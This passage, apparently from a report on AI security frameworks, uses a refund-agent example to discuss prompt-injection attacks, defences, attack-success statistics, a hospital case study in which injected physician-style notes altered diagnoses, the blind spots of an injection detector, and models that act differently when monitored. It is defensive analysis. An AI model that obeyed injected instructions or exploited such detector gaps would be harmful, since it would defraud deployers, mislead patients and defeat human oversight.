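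Some attacks on the refund agent are on the border between direct and indirect. A customer who hides an instruction in her own receipt is the system's user, as in a direct attack, but the instruction arrives inside a document, as in an indirect one. Two suppliers could count the same test under different headings, so comparing the actual test emails is safer than comparing totals for each class.

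Each class in the taxonomy has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, that testers can use in their records. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, so anyone copying identifiers should check them against the main text. The taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on the platforms beneath AI systems, such as a thief stealing the payment tool's key and paying himself directly. It also excludes costly mistakes that an agent makes when nobody is attacking it. OWASP, a security group, publishes lists that include some of the same attacks under different categories.

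### What defences can guarantee

In adversarial training, developers generate new manipulated inputs throughout training and add them to the training data with their correct labels. Stronger attacks during training produce a more resistant model. The method needs much more computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Its effectiveness is supported by tests rather than proof, so there is no guaranteed limit on how often an attack unlike those in the training data will succeed.

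Certified methods come with a proof of resistance. In randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them all and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the input smaller than a calculated size can alter that answer. Size is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The proof covers only some inputs, and how many depends on the model and the size of change allowed for.

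This kind of bound suits images, since small changes to pixels leave a picture looking the same. It is harder to apply to text, where a tiny change can reverse the meaning, such as deleting "not" from "the headphones are not faulty". A related method for language models, SmoothLLM, sends several randomly altered versions of a prompt to the model and combines the answers. This multiplies the number of model calls and may lower the quality of the answer.

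Formal verification proves a property of the network itself by mathematical analysis. It has worked on smaller networks, but the computation grows too quickly with network size to be practical for a large language model.

A guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Differential privacy, the main certified defence against attacks on training data, adds noise so that a computation's result reveals little about any one record. In its simplest version, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, that limit is about 2.7. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, for which the same formula gives a limit of more than 300 million. Actual leakage may be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst case, but such a loose bound offers little reassurance by itself. Vassilev and colleagues recommend also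 measuring leakage in practice, for instance by planting artificial records and trying to recover them.

Input filters can remove many attacks, but they are not guaranteed to catch all of them, and attackers can target the filter itself. Other measures mark untrusted text in the prompt or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over those in documents. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current measures do not fully protect against injection, and suggest designing applications to allow for injections that sometimes succeed.

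Such designs limit what injected text can reach. The retailer could have one model, with no access to tools, read each email and pass on only an order number and a reason code. A second model could then use the payment tool without seeing the email, so it would not receive an injected instruction to email a stranger.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes a more elaborate design called CaMeL. It derives the sequence of steps from the trusted user's request, so nothing the agent retrieves later can change the sequence. It also attaches permissions to each piece of data to block unauthorised transfers. CaMeL solved most tasks in a public set of agent tests with provable security, though its protections made the agent somewhat less useful. For the refund agent, the steps would have to come from the retailer's own procedure, because the user is a customer whom the retailer has no reason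 to trust.

These designs can give firm guarantees about actions and the movement of data, but not about whether the content is true. For example, a customer who lies about a fault can still get the reason code "faulty" into the permitted field.

### Measuring attack success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In Zhang's tests of direct injection, an attack succeeded if the model agreed in one reply. With a working payment tool, the retailer could instead count the attempts that moved money out of its account.

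An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The assumption that attempts are independent is a strong one. A 1% success rate could arise because one wording in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, repeating a failed wording is useless, but an attacker who tries all hundred is certain to succeed.

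Detection lowers the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of leading the retailer to block the attacker, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%, no matter how long they try. This limit holds only if the attacker cannot return under a new name, so the retailer might block the payment card or delivery address as well as the email address.

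Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n. After 300 tests without a success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time, so 300 clean tests are far too few to support the claim of at most 5% in 100 attempts. That claim requires a success rate of at most about 0.05% per attempt, which would take about 5,800 independent tests without a success to support. Automated tests might reach that number. If they can't, the retailer can reduce the number of attempts available to each customer or rely on the fixed checks in the payment tool.

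Testing with a fixed set of attacks also overstates resistance to attackers who adapt. An agent can easily achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so the retailer should measure how many honest claims the same version handles correctly. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating such properties together because improving one often worsens another. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate also determines how much work the alerts create.

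### A hospital application before and after a redesign

Kearns used TRiSM to guide the redesign of an application that writes medical reports, and measured attack success before and after. For Covid-19 cases, the application also runs an image classifier on the patient's chest X-ray and retrieves similar X-rays from a knowledge base. The patient records were synthetic.

In the original design, one agent had access to every tool. The software built prompts from copies of records on the user's side of the connection, where a logged-in user could read and change them. The database's access rules did not protect these copies. All requests also shared one conversation, so an injection by one user could expose another patient's report.

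The redesign divides the work among four agents. A router selects the agents and tools without seeing patient data, and the other three search patient records, examine X-rays and write the report. The server builds the prompts, and each agent handles a single call and keeps no conversation history. A policy file lists the tools each agent may call, and the software blocks and logs any other call. A detector screens the text of each request at the start, and a further check looks for unauthorised tool calls before an agent's output is passed on.

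Kearns ran 500 attack trials on the two designs, using five small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and 20 scenarios for each of three attack routes. Data-field attacks put text into fields such as clinical notes, and poisoned retrieval put it into the notes attached to X-rays in the knowledge base. Network attacks altered the request on its way to the server, and applied only to the original design because the redesigned server takes no prompt text from the user's copy.

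| Attacks | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned retrieval | 31% | 10% |
| Data fields | 42% | 25% |
| Network | 59% | Not applicable |
| Aims outside the report task | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Changing the diagnosis through poisoned retrieval | 48% | 20% |
| Changing the diagnosis through data fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last three rows regroup the trials in the first two by the attacker's aim.

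The overall reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. Kearns ran each combination of scenario and model under both designs, so the results could be compared in pairs. For poisoned retrieval, 22 attacks worked only against the original and one worked only against the redesign. For data fields, the counts were 21 and 4. If the redesign made no difference, the two counts in each comparison should be about equal. Because the five models faced the same scenarios, the trials were not fully independent, so Kearns also compared whole scenarios. Both reductions remained statistically significant, though the result for data fields was weaker (p = 0.039).

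The attacker's aim mattered more than the route. Attacks outside the report task tried to disclose data, misuse tools or replace the report altogether. They needed something that the redesign withheld, and only 3 of 120 worked. Those three revealed the system prompt, a list of tools or processing details, but no patient records. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. These attacks needed no extra tool or data, because the report writer's job already includes stating a diagnosis.

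The two most persistent attacks were written to look like a physician's note with a request for a particular Covid-19 probability. Both succeeded against every model under both designs. The pooled success rate of 25% averages over attacks whose individual rates differ widely, and an attacker who finds one of these two notes can expect it to work nearly every time.

Kearns hypothesizes that the redesign helped against poisoned retrieval but not against attacks through data fields because of how the text reaches the report writer. Retrieved notes reach it only through another agent's structured output, while clinical notes reach it directly. This explanation is plausible, but Kearns did not log how each agent handled the retrieved text.

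The tool attacks show how much the definition of success matters. Seven of 25 worked on the original design and none on the redesign. In six of those seven, however, the model still tried to make the injected call, and the policy file stopped it. Had Kearns counted attempted calls, the redesign would have seemed to achieve very little. No successes in 25 trials is also a small sample, and Kearns gives an upper limit of 13.3%. (The formula behind it is slightly more cautious than 3/n, which gives 12%.)

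The improvement in security did not reduce accuracy. Across 800 ordinary reports, the share that met all of Kearns's criteria rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. Cost rose by at most 20% for four of the five models, and by 51% for the fifth on Covid-19 reports.

### How the detector scores a request

Kearns's detector combines three scores. The similarity score measures how close the text's embedding is to the nearest of 55 reference phrases typical of injections. The anomaly score measures its distance from the average of harmless examples, and reaches 1 at three times their typical distance. The keyword score adds a fixed amount for each of five categories of suspicious words in the text, up to 0.6. The total, capped at 1, is:

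risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keyword score

The software rejects and logs a request with a risk of 0.70 or more. It allows a request with a risk between 0.40 and 0.70 but logs it as suspicious.

A request with no suspicious keywords, a similarity of 0.60 and an anomaly score of 0.50 has a risk of 0.39 + 0.175 = 0.565, so the software logs it and lets it through. If the same request had a similarity of 0.80 and an anomaly score of 0.60, its risk would be 0.52 + 0.21 = 0.73, and the software would reject it.

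Before copying the formula, the retailer would need to know how the weights limit what the detector catches. If the anomaly score cannot exceed 1, it contributes at most 0.35, which is below even the threshold for logging. An extremely unusual text that resembles none of the 55 phrases and contains no keywords would therefore pass without being logged. So despite its anomaly score, the detector mostly recognises known kinds of attack. Similarity alone contributes at most 0.65, so the software rejects even a copy of a reference phrase only if another score raises the total.

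In the experiment, the detector rejected two of the 20 data-field scenarios, both of which contained stock phrases about ignoring or overriding instructions. It missed the physician's notes and the texts that split suspicious words into pieces, and it did not screen retrieved material. It rejected no legitimate report requests. With 400 reports under the redesign, the 3/n rule would put the false-positive rate below about 0.75%, but only if the requests were independent. Repeated runs of the same cases would weaken the evidence.

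### How far the result carries

The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the original. The detector stopped at most six of them and the policy file another six. It is unclear which control stopped the other 31, because Kearns tested the controls together and the final output check kept no log. The comparison also somewhat overstates the redesign's benefit, because the original let users edit the prompt in transit, a serious flaw that an ordinary security review would probably have found. Kearns proposes testing a single agent with the same protections next, which would show whether dividing the work among several agents adds any protection.

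One person wrote the attacks, the detector's phrases and the thresholds, and also judged the results knowing which design had produced them. Each scenario ran once per model, and none of the attackers adapted to the finished defences. Larger models may behave differently. Kearns grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results, and has not released the attack set. Kearns works for a partner of the company whose platform hosts the application, though the employer had no role in the study.

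The link to TRiSM is loose. Kearns's five principles (governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection) match neither Gartner's 2021 categories nor its 2025 layers. Kearns puts the injection detector under fairness, reasoning that injected content biases the output, but it would fit at least as well under runtime inspection. A designer could have derived most of these controls from least privilege, an older security principle that gives each component only the access it needs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for restricting access than for TRiSM as a method.

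Kearns proposes a further change, not yet tested, to counter the attacks on the diagnosis. The application would write the image classifier's result into the report after the language model had finished, so that no injected text could alter it. Software would then compare the model's summary with that result and send any disagreement to a person. The refund agent's payment tool can similarly take amounts and dates from the order record. No record shows whether one side of a customer's headphones is silent, so the retailer would still have to ask for the headphones back or accept some false claims.

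## Overlap with AI risk-management frameworks

A company can check every refund, log every anomaly and test its defences, and still have nobody with the authority to turn the agent off. Frameworks for managing AI risk as a whole cover questions of authority as well as the technical functions. The two that the retailer is most likely to meet are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. NIST AI 800-4, a 2026 report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues, adds a set of categories and a long list of problems that practitioners have not solved.

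### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, according to its overview page of the same name. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any kind of AI system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Under govern, the retailer decides who answers for the refund agent and how often to review its risk management. Under map, it records the agent's purpose and components, the people the agent could harm and the losses the retailer will tolerate, then decides whether to deploy the agent. Under measure, it tests and monitors the risks it has mapped. Under manage, it assigns money and staff to the most serious risks and plans how to respond to incidents. Govern applies throughout the other three. Organisations may perform the functions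 in any order, although NIST expects most to start with map once governance is in place.

The functions break down into 72 outcomes, each a state an organisation should reach. Four of these outcomes directly concern monitoring and attack resistance.

| Outcome | NIST's wording, in part | A possible version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.4 | The system's "functionality and behavior" are "monitored when in production" | Staff compare the share of wrong refunds each week with the share in testing |
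| MEASURE 2.7 | "Security and resilience" are "evaluated and documented" | Testers try hidden instructions after every change and keep the results |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms exist to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use | The duty manager can switch off the payment tool at any hour |
| MANAGE 4.1 | "Post-deployment AI system monitoring plans are implemented" | A written plan covers appeals, incidents, recovery and changes to the agent |

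Both MEASURE outcomes apply to what the organisation identified under MAP. If the retailer didn't list PDF attachments as an input, its monitoring could cover everything it did list and still never examine a PDF.

MANAGE 2.4 applies to the whole system rather than a single payment, and a drill is the best evidence that an organization meets it. If a bad update takes effect at 2 a.m. and the only person allowed to disable the agent arrives at 8 a.m., the agent will have handled about 2,400 emails by then, at its average rate of about 400 an hour.

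### From outcomes to methods

The outcomes do not specify how to monitor. NIST's Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework, suggests actions for each outcome. For MEASURE 2.4, the Playbook's *Measure* chapter recommends looking for anomalies with control limits, confidence intervals, integrity constraints or machine learning.

Control limits mark the range where a number normally stays. If the agent pays an average of 20 refunds an hour with a standard deviation of 4, limits at three standard deviations are 8 and 32. A confidence interval helps with small samples. If staff check 200 replies and find 10 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, so the result does not show that the rate has changed from the 4% found in testing.

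An integrity constraint is a condition that data must always meet, such as that a refund never exceeds the order's value. A breach is an anomaly in the Playbook's terms, but Axelsson would have classed the check as policy detection, because somebody decided in advance what to forbid. So two companies could run the same check and report it under different names.

The Playbook also recommends alerts when live data differ from test data, and advises anyone who finds an anomaly to consider whether the error has spread. For example, if the agent has written a wrong delivery date into an order record, the mistake will carry into every later case that uses the record.

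For MEASURE 2.7, the Playbook suggests red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and metrics such as downtime, the rate of anomalous events and time-to-bypass. Time-to-bypass is how long testers need to get past a defence, so it depends on how fast they work. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, testers need 100 attempts on average. Software that makes 50 attempts an hour takes about two hours, while a person who writes ten a day takes about ten days. A supplier who quotes a time-to-bypass should therefore also give the rate of attempts.

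Downtime has a different weakness as evidence because it reflects resilience, which NIST treats as only one part of security. For example, an agent could pay every fraudulent claim without having any downtime.

NIST's *Manage* chapter contains the closest counterpart to enforcement. Its suggested controls include business rules that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts, which would cover the retailer's $100 limit. The Playbook also advises organisations to decide in advance how to respond to an alert, with human review of an action as one option. But these are suggestions, and none of the 72 outcomes requires a check on every transaction. MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to requiring one, since it calls for safety metrics to reflect real-time monitoring.

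### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) carried a notice that the framework was being revised. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Some outcomes under govern and map mention diversity, but none of the four in the table touches on these subjects, so the ordered changes alone would not affect them. NIST may revise more than it was told to, however, so anyone who cites an outcome by number should also give the version.

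According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Newer NIST documents have adopted the term, including a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents released on 9 November (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk also reports that NIST plans to study how monitoring and logging should change to support incident investigations. A search for "AI monitoring" alone may miss the results of that study, since they may use the new term.

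### ISO/IEC 42001 and certification

ISO uses "management system" to mean the policies, responsibilities, processes and reviews through which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets them, but certification does not establish the error rate of any one agent.

The numbered clauses form a cycle. Suppose the retailer identifies hidden instructions in receipts as a risk (clause 6.1.2) and plans to treat it with a limit in the payment tool (6.1.3). Monitoring (9.1) shows that the tool refused 30 payments last quarter. An internal audit (9.2) finds that nobody reviewed five of the refusals. The retailer has to correct the cause (10.2), and senior managers consider the matter at their next review (9.3). An auditor would want to see records of each step.

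Annex A of the standard lists controls, and Annex B gives guidance on them under matching numbers. NIST has mapped the outcomes of the AI RMF to the standard's final draft. It pairs MEASURE 2.4 with clause 9.1 and two controls, which the table lists by their Annex A numbers.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Subject | Possible evidence at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 9.1 | Monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation | Quarterly figures on refusals, errors and overdue reviews |
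| A.6.2.6 | Operation and monitoring of the AI system | A procedure that names the checks, their owners and the response to an alert |
| A.6.2.8 | Recording of event logs | The log of one refund, from the email to the payment |

The control on operation and monitoring is broad. NIST pairs it with 15 of the 72 outcomes, ranging from retiring a system to telling people about incidents. A supplier who claims to meet this control could have a live monitor or a monthly review of the previous month's figures.

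Attack resistance is harder to find. NIST matches MEASURE 2.7 with seven controls, on subjects such as development data, staff roles and impact assessment, but none has "security" or "attack" in its title. One covers alignment with the organisation's other policies, which presumably include its security policy. MANAGE 2.4 likewise has no matching control with a title about switching a system off. Titles are only a rough guide to content, and the matching used a draft. Still, the retailer should ask for the attack tests themselves rather than accept a certificate as evidence that a supplier's product withstands injection.

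### What NIST AI 800-4 reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, held three workshops in April and May 2025. Participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Attendance at the three events adds up to 216, although an appendix gives the total as over 250. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme.

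Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement as monitoring, so even a yearly customer survey about the refund agent qualifies. Their definition excludes the enforcement half of Gartner's "runtime inspection and enforcement," because actions such as blocking a payment are not measurements. It also excludes measurements of the wider world, such as how many firms have adopted AI.

The six categories come from the workshops and the literature. NIST's 9 March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, offers them as a common language for the field.

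| Category | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds with the wrong amount |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Time the order search takes to respond |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's interaction with the system | Share of customers who misread the agent's reply |
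| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Share of test injections that lead to a payment |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Time before a stuck customer reaches a person |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | Effect on shoppers if most retailers used similar agents |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, while security took up a larger share of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. That is plausible, but the proportions are weak evidence because two of the workshops were by invitation and the papers were not a random sample. The review also covers papers only up to June 2025, so it misses much of the recent work on monitoring agents.

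Participants' broadest complaint was a lack of trusted standards and guidelines. Some did not know what to measure, and others did not know of any independently assessed monitoring tools. One paper in the review suggests that useful methods may already exist in research that was framed differently. The retailer's options partly support this, since the population stability index came from banking and Axelsson worked out the problem of false alarms for computer networks in 1999.

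Baselines were a second gap. Participants asked whether anybody had established them, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

Missing ground truth is a harder problem, because a baseline is of limited use without correct answers to compare the system's outputs with. In live use, these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The retailer can check a refund amount at once, but it learns whether a pair of headphones was faulty only when they come back. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the retailer may never find out. An error rate based on cases with known answers will therefore tend to miss wrongful refusals.

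Fragmented logs made it difficult to reconstruct events, and a shared case number solves only part of the problem. When several agents work on separate machines, message delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant. A log might show a payment before the order search that justified it, even though the search came first. The law can also hinder logging, since activity records may contain personal data that a deployer cannot share with its provider without consent.

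The only barrier specific to security was detecting deceptive behaviour, in which a model acts differently when somebody is monitoring it. Deceptive behaviour differs from prompt injection because the monitored model may itself be working against the monitor. A test that only sends hostile emails to the refund agent would not check for this behaviour.

Incident logs record problems case by case, so they can miss large-scale impacts. If the agent underpays 20,000 customers by one dollar each, hardly anyone will complain, and the log may contain no incident even though customers have lost $20,000.

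NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al.) documents these problems but prescribes no method, metric or threshold for solving them. It contains no requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with it. A supplier's claim to "cover all six categories" means only that it measures something in each.

### Where the three functions fit

The technical functions from Gartner's scheme have a place in each document, but not always a separate one.

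| Function | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI 800-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime inspection and enforcement | MEASURE 2.4 for inspection; business rules in the Playbook for enforcement | A.6.2.6 for operation and A.6.2.8 for the record | Functionality, compliance or security, depending on the check; no place for enforcement |
| Anomaly detection | MEASURE 2.4, with the rate of anomalous events also under MEASURE 2.7 | Clause 9.1 and A.6.2.6 | Mostly functionality, or security if the anomaly suggests an attack |
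| Attack resistance | MEASURE 2.7 | No control with a matching title | Security |

A single check can belong to several categories. When the payment tool compares a refund with the value of the order, it can catch a misread number, a breach of the retailer's policy or the effect of a hidden instruction. NIST AI 800-4 classes these as functionality, compliance and security issues, respectively. One log entry could support monitoring in all three categories if it records why the tool refused the payment.

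TRiSM mainly adds enforcement on each transaction. An organisation could meet MEASURE 2.4 by observing wrong refunds and MANAGE 2.4 by shutting the agent down after too many of them, but it could lose a lot of money before the shutdown. A tool that blocks bad payments and lets good ones through prevents that loss, and Gartner requires this capability for products in its TRiSM category.

TRiSM, at least as Gartner describes it publicly, includes little about effects on people outside the organisation. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 100 of 10,000 honest emails, a false-positive rate of 1%. If people writing in a second language sent 1,000 of those emails and 50 of the blocked ones, the rate for that group is 5%. For everyone else it is 50 in 9,000, or about 0.6%. A dashboard with only the overall rate would not show this difference. The AI RMF has an outcome on fairness and bias, and its Playbook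 recommends separate results for different groups. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society.

The wrongly blocked customer also needs a way to object. MEASURE 3.3 calls for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. Runtime software may refer a case to staff when its confidence is low, but that doesn't help a customer it has wrongly blocked with high confidence.

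Human factors and large-scale impacts get little attention in TRiSM for a similar reason. A program on the path of live requests can read the agent's reply, but it cannot detect whether the customer understood it or whether staff have begun to approve whatever the agent proposes. To find out, the retailer would have to interview customers and give staff test cases. It could use runtime logs to choose which customers to interview.

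### Whether the frameworks are too general

One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. Another said that metrics were calculated differently for each use case, which kept the organisation from building common monitoring tools. A paper in their review warns that without standard metrics, measures of performance can be misleading.

Suppose one retailer looks at its agent's average customer rating once a month, while another checks every refund before payment. Both monitor how their system behaves in production, so both can claim to meet MEASURE 2.4. The first retailer has broken no rule, because NIST says that the framework's actions are not a checklist and lets organisations select among the outcomes. A customer or an insurer therefore cannot tell from these claims which agent is safer.

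Defenders of general frameworks can argue that monitoring depends heavily on the use. An hourly count of refunds has no equivalent in a hospital application that writes reports, and an error rate that a shop can tolerate may be unacceptable in a diagnosis. Detailed requirements also become outdated quickly. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who argue that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Fixed numbers are also easy to misuse, as with the usual cut-offs for the population stability index.

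NIST adds detail through profiles, which are versions of the framework for a particular technology or sector. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Profiles may narrow the gap, although a profile for all of generative AI still has to suit both the shop and the hospital.

The defence justifies letting organisations choose their own numbers, but not letting them leave the numbers out. A framework could require every user to write down the baseline, threshold, coverage and delay of each check, along with the response to an alert, and let each user choose the values. The retailer can do this for MEASURE 2.4 without waiting for a revision. It might write statements that an outsider could test in an afternoon, such as that the payment tool compares every refund with the order before paying, that a program raises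 an alert when hourly refunds fall below 8 or rise above 32, and that the duty manager responds within 30 minutes.

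## Overlap with security frameworks and threat catalogues

The outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework include evaluating security, but they do not list the attacks to evaluate against. Security threat catalogues list attacks, and security control documents describe what an organisation should have in place, such as a log of every payment.

A retailer that works only from a threat catalogue may understand hidden instructions well but have nobody assigned to stop them. If it works only from a control document, it can have access rules, logs and an incident plan without having considered that an attack could arrive in a PDF receipt. Threats and controls also do not match one to one. A single payment limit covers several threats, and a hidden instruction may require a text scan, a payment check and a person to investigate.

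Some documents both describe threats and give controls for them. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the online guide AI Exchange, does this for attacks made through the inputs of a running system. It also calls these "runtime adversarial attacks", and they include evasion, prompt injection, data extraction and resource exhaustion.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of ten security risks. Two of the lists concern language models, and the refund agent needs both. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the list for language-model applications treats the model as a component inside an application, while the list for agentic applications treats it as an actor that has tools, carries memory between sessions and causes effects elsewhere.

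OWASP's language-model list reached its third edition in August 2026. Invicti, which sells security testing, gives the fullest public account of how OWASP compiled it. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking. A record of incidents counts for the rest, and earlier editions had no such check on the vote. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify.

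Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that few clean cases reach a public database because teams fight injection so hard. That is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because a risk that rarely materialised would produce the same low count. The count may also be low because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published software. A retailer that loses $400 to a hidden instruction would probably never appear in one.

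By contrast, misinformation, OWASP's term for credible but wrong output, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP moved it up two places, reasoning that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when an agent bases a tool call on it. In the refund agent, this would be a fault rather than an attack, so a security list can include harm that no adversary caused.

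The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but changed the numbers of eight.

| 2026 number and name | 2025 number | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Hidden text in a receipt asks for $400 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM06 | The payment tool accepts any amount and any bank account |
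| LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM03 | An outside tool behaves differently after an update |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | A fraud ring's claims end up in training data |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | One email sets off a very long and costly computation |
| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | The agent invents a delivery date and pays on the strength of it |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | A customer gets the agent to describe its tools |
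| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | A search for policy pages returns private records |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | A reply loads an image from a web address that contains customer data |

A contract from early 2026 that cites "LLM06" without a year refers to excessive agency if the parties used the 2025 list. A reader who looks up the number today will find unbounded consumption, and may check the supplier's spending limits instead of its payment limits.

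Several entries call for checks at different points. Prompt injection calls for checks on inputs and retrieved content, excessive agency for checks on tool calls, and the entries on disclosure and output handling for checks on replies. Unbounded consumption calls for a running total of usage. According to Invicti, OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient, and recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps and circuit breakers that halt an agent. For example, if an ordinary email costs two cents to process and one written to drive up costs takes $2, a limit of 100 emails an hour would still let one sender run up $200 an hour.

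Poisoning is harder to inspect at runtime because it happens before the request arrives. The retailer's live checks can catch only its effects, such as a forbidden payment.

The agentic list numbers its risks from ASI01 to ASI10 and includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. OWASP published the first edition, labelled 2026, on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. *From LLM to agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes how this list extends prompt injection. A manipulated agent can change its plan, call privileged tools, store the attacker's instructions in memory and pass them to connected systems. If the refund agent keeps notes on each customer, a hidden line copied from an email into those notes could affect a claim made months later, when the agent no longer has the email in its context.

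Sorting an attack into these entries takes judgement. Kearns mapped the attacks on the medical-report application to both lists. Kearns put the poisoned notes in the X-ray knowledge base under LLM01 rather than LLM09, which covers the search systems behind such a knowledge base, because the harmful part was an instruction and did not depend on how the search worked. In the agentic list, the same attack came under ASI06, memory and context poisoning. Kearns also classified the attackers' aims separately from their routes, so an injection meant to misuse a tool has one entry for the route (LLM01) and another for the aim (LLM03).

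Security vendors are among the OWASP project's sponsors and contributors, according to the announcement of the new edition of its list (OWASP, 2026). That does not make the ranking wrong, but a retailer should set priorities by its own possible losses. An invented product feature and a payment tool with no spending limit may be four places apart in the list, while the losses they cause may differ by thousands of dollars.

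### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the pattern of MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, which covers attacks on conventional computer networks. ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it), but does not rank any of its entries. Tactics run from reconnaissance to impact. The catalogue also includes case studies of how particular attackers or researchers combined techniques, and a separate list of mitigations.

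The sequence of steps in an attack is the useful part for runtime monitoring. A thief might read the public returns policy, file a few small claims to learn how the agent responds, hide an instruction in a receipt, get the agent to call the payment tool, and collect the money. A text scan examines only the hidden instruction, but a rule that links claims with the same delivery address might reveal the earlier small claims before any large payment.

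ATLAS lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, with separate entries under it for the direct and indirect forms. MITRE revises the catalogue from time to time rather than in yearly editions, so test records should state the version as well as the identifier.

Published mappings save teams some of the work of matching the catalogues. The 2026 OWASP list for language models has an appendix that maps its ten risks to stated versions of nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and the AI Risk Management Framework. By Invicti's account, the nine include none of the four control documents described next. The closest to a control list among them is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. OWASP has also announced a separate crosswalk to established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

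### Four control documents and their status

Two of the four main control documents are still in preparation. The table gives each document's status in late 2026 and where in it a team would look for logging, testing and response.

| Document | Status | Logging and anomalies | Testing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Detect function | Identify function, which includes lessons from security tests | Respond and Recover functions |
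| NIST's SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Concept paper and one annotated outline | Event logging (AU-2) and system monitoring (SI-4) in the general catalogue | Penetration testing (CA-8) | Incident handling (IR-4) |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final since December 2025 | Principle 12 | Principle 9 | Principle 11 for updates and mitigations |
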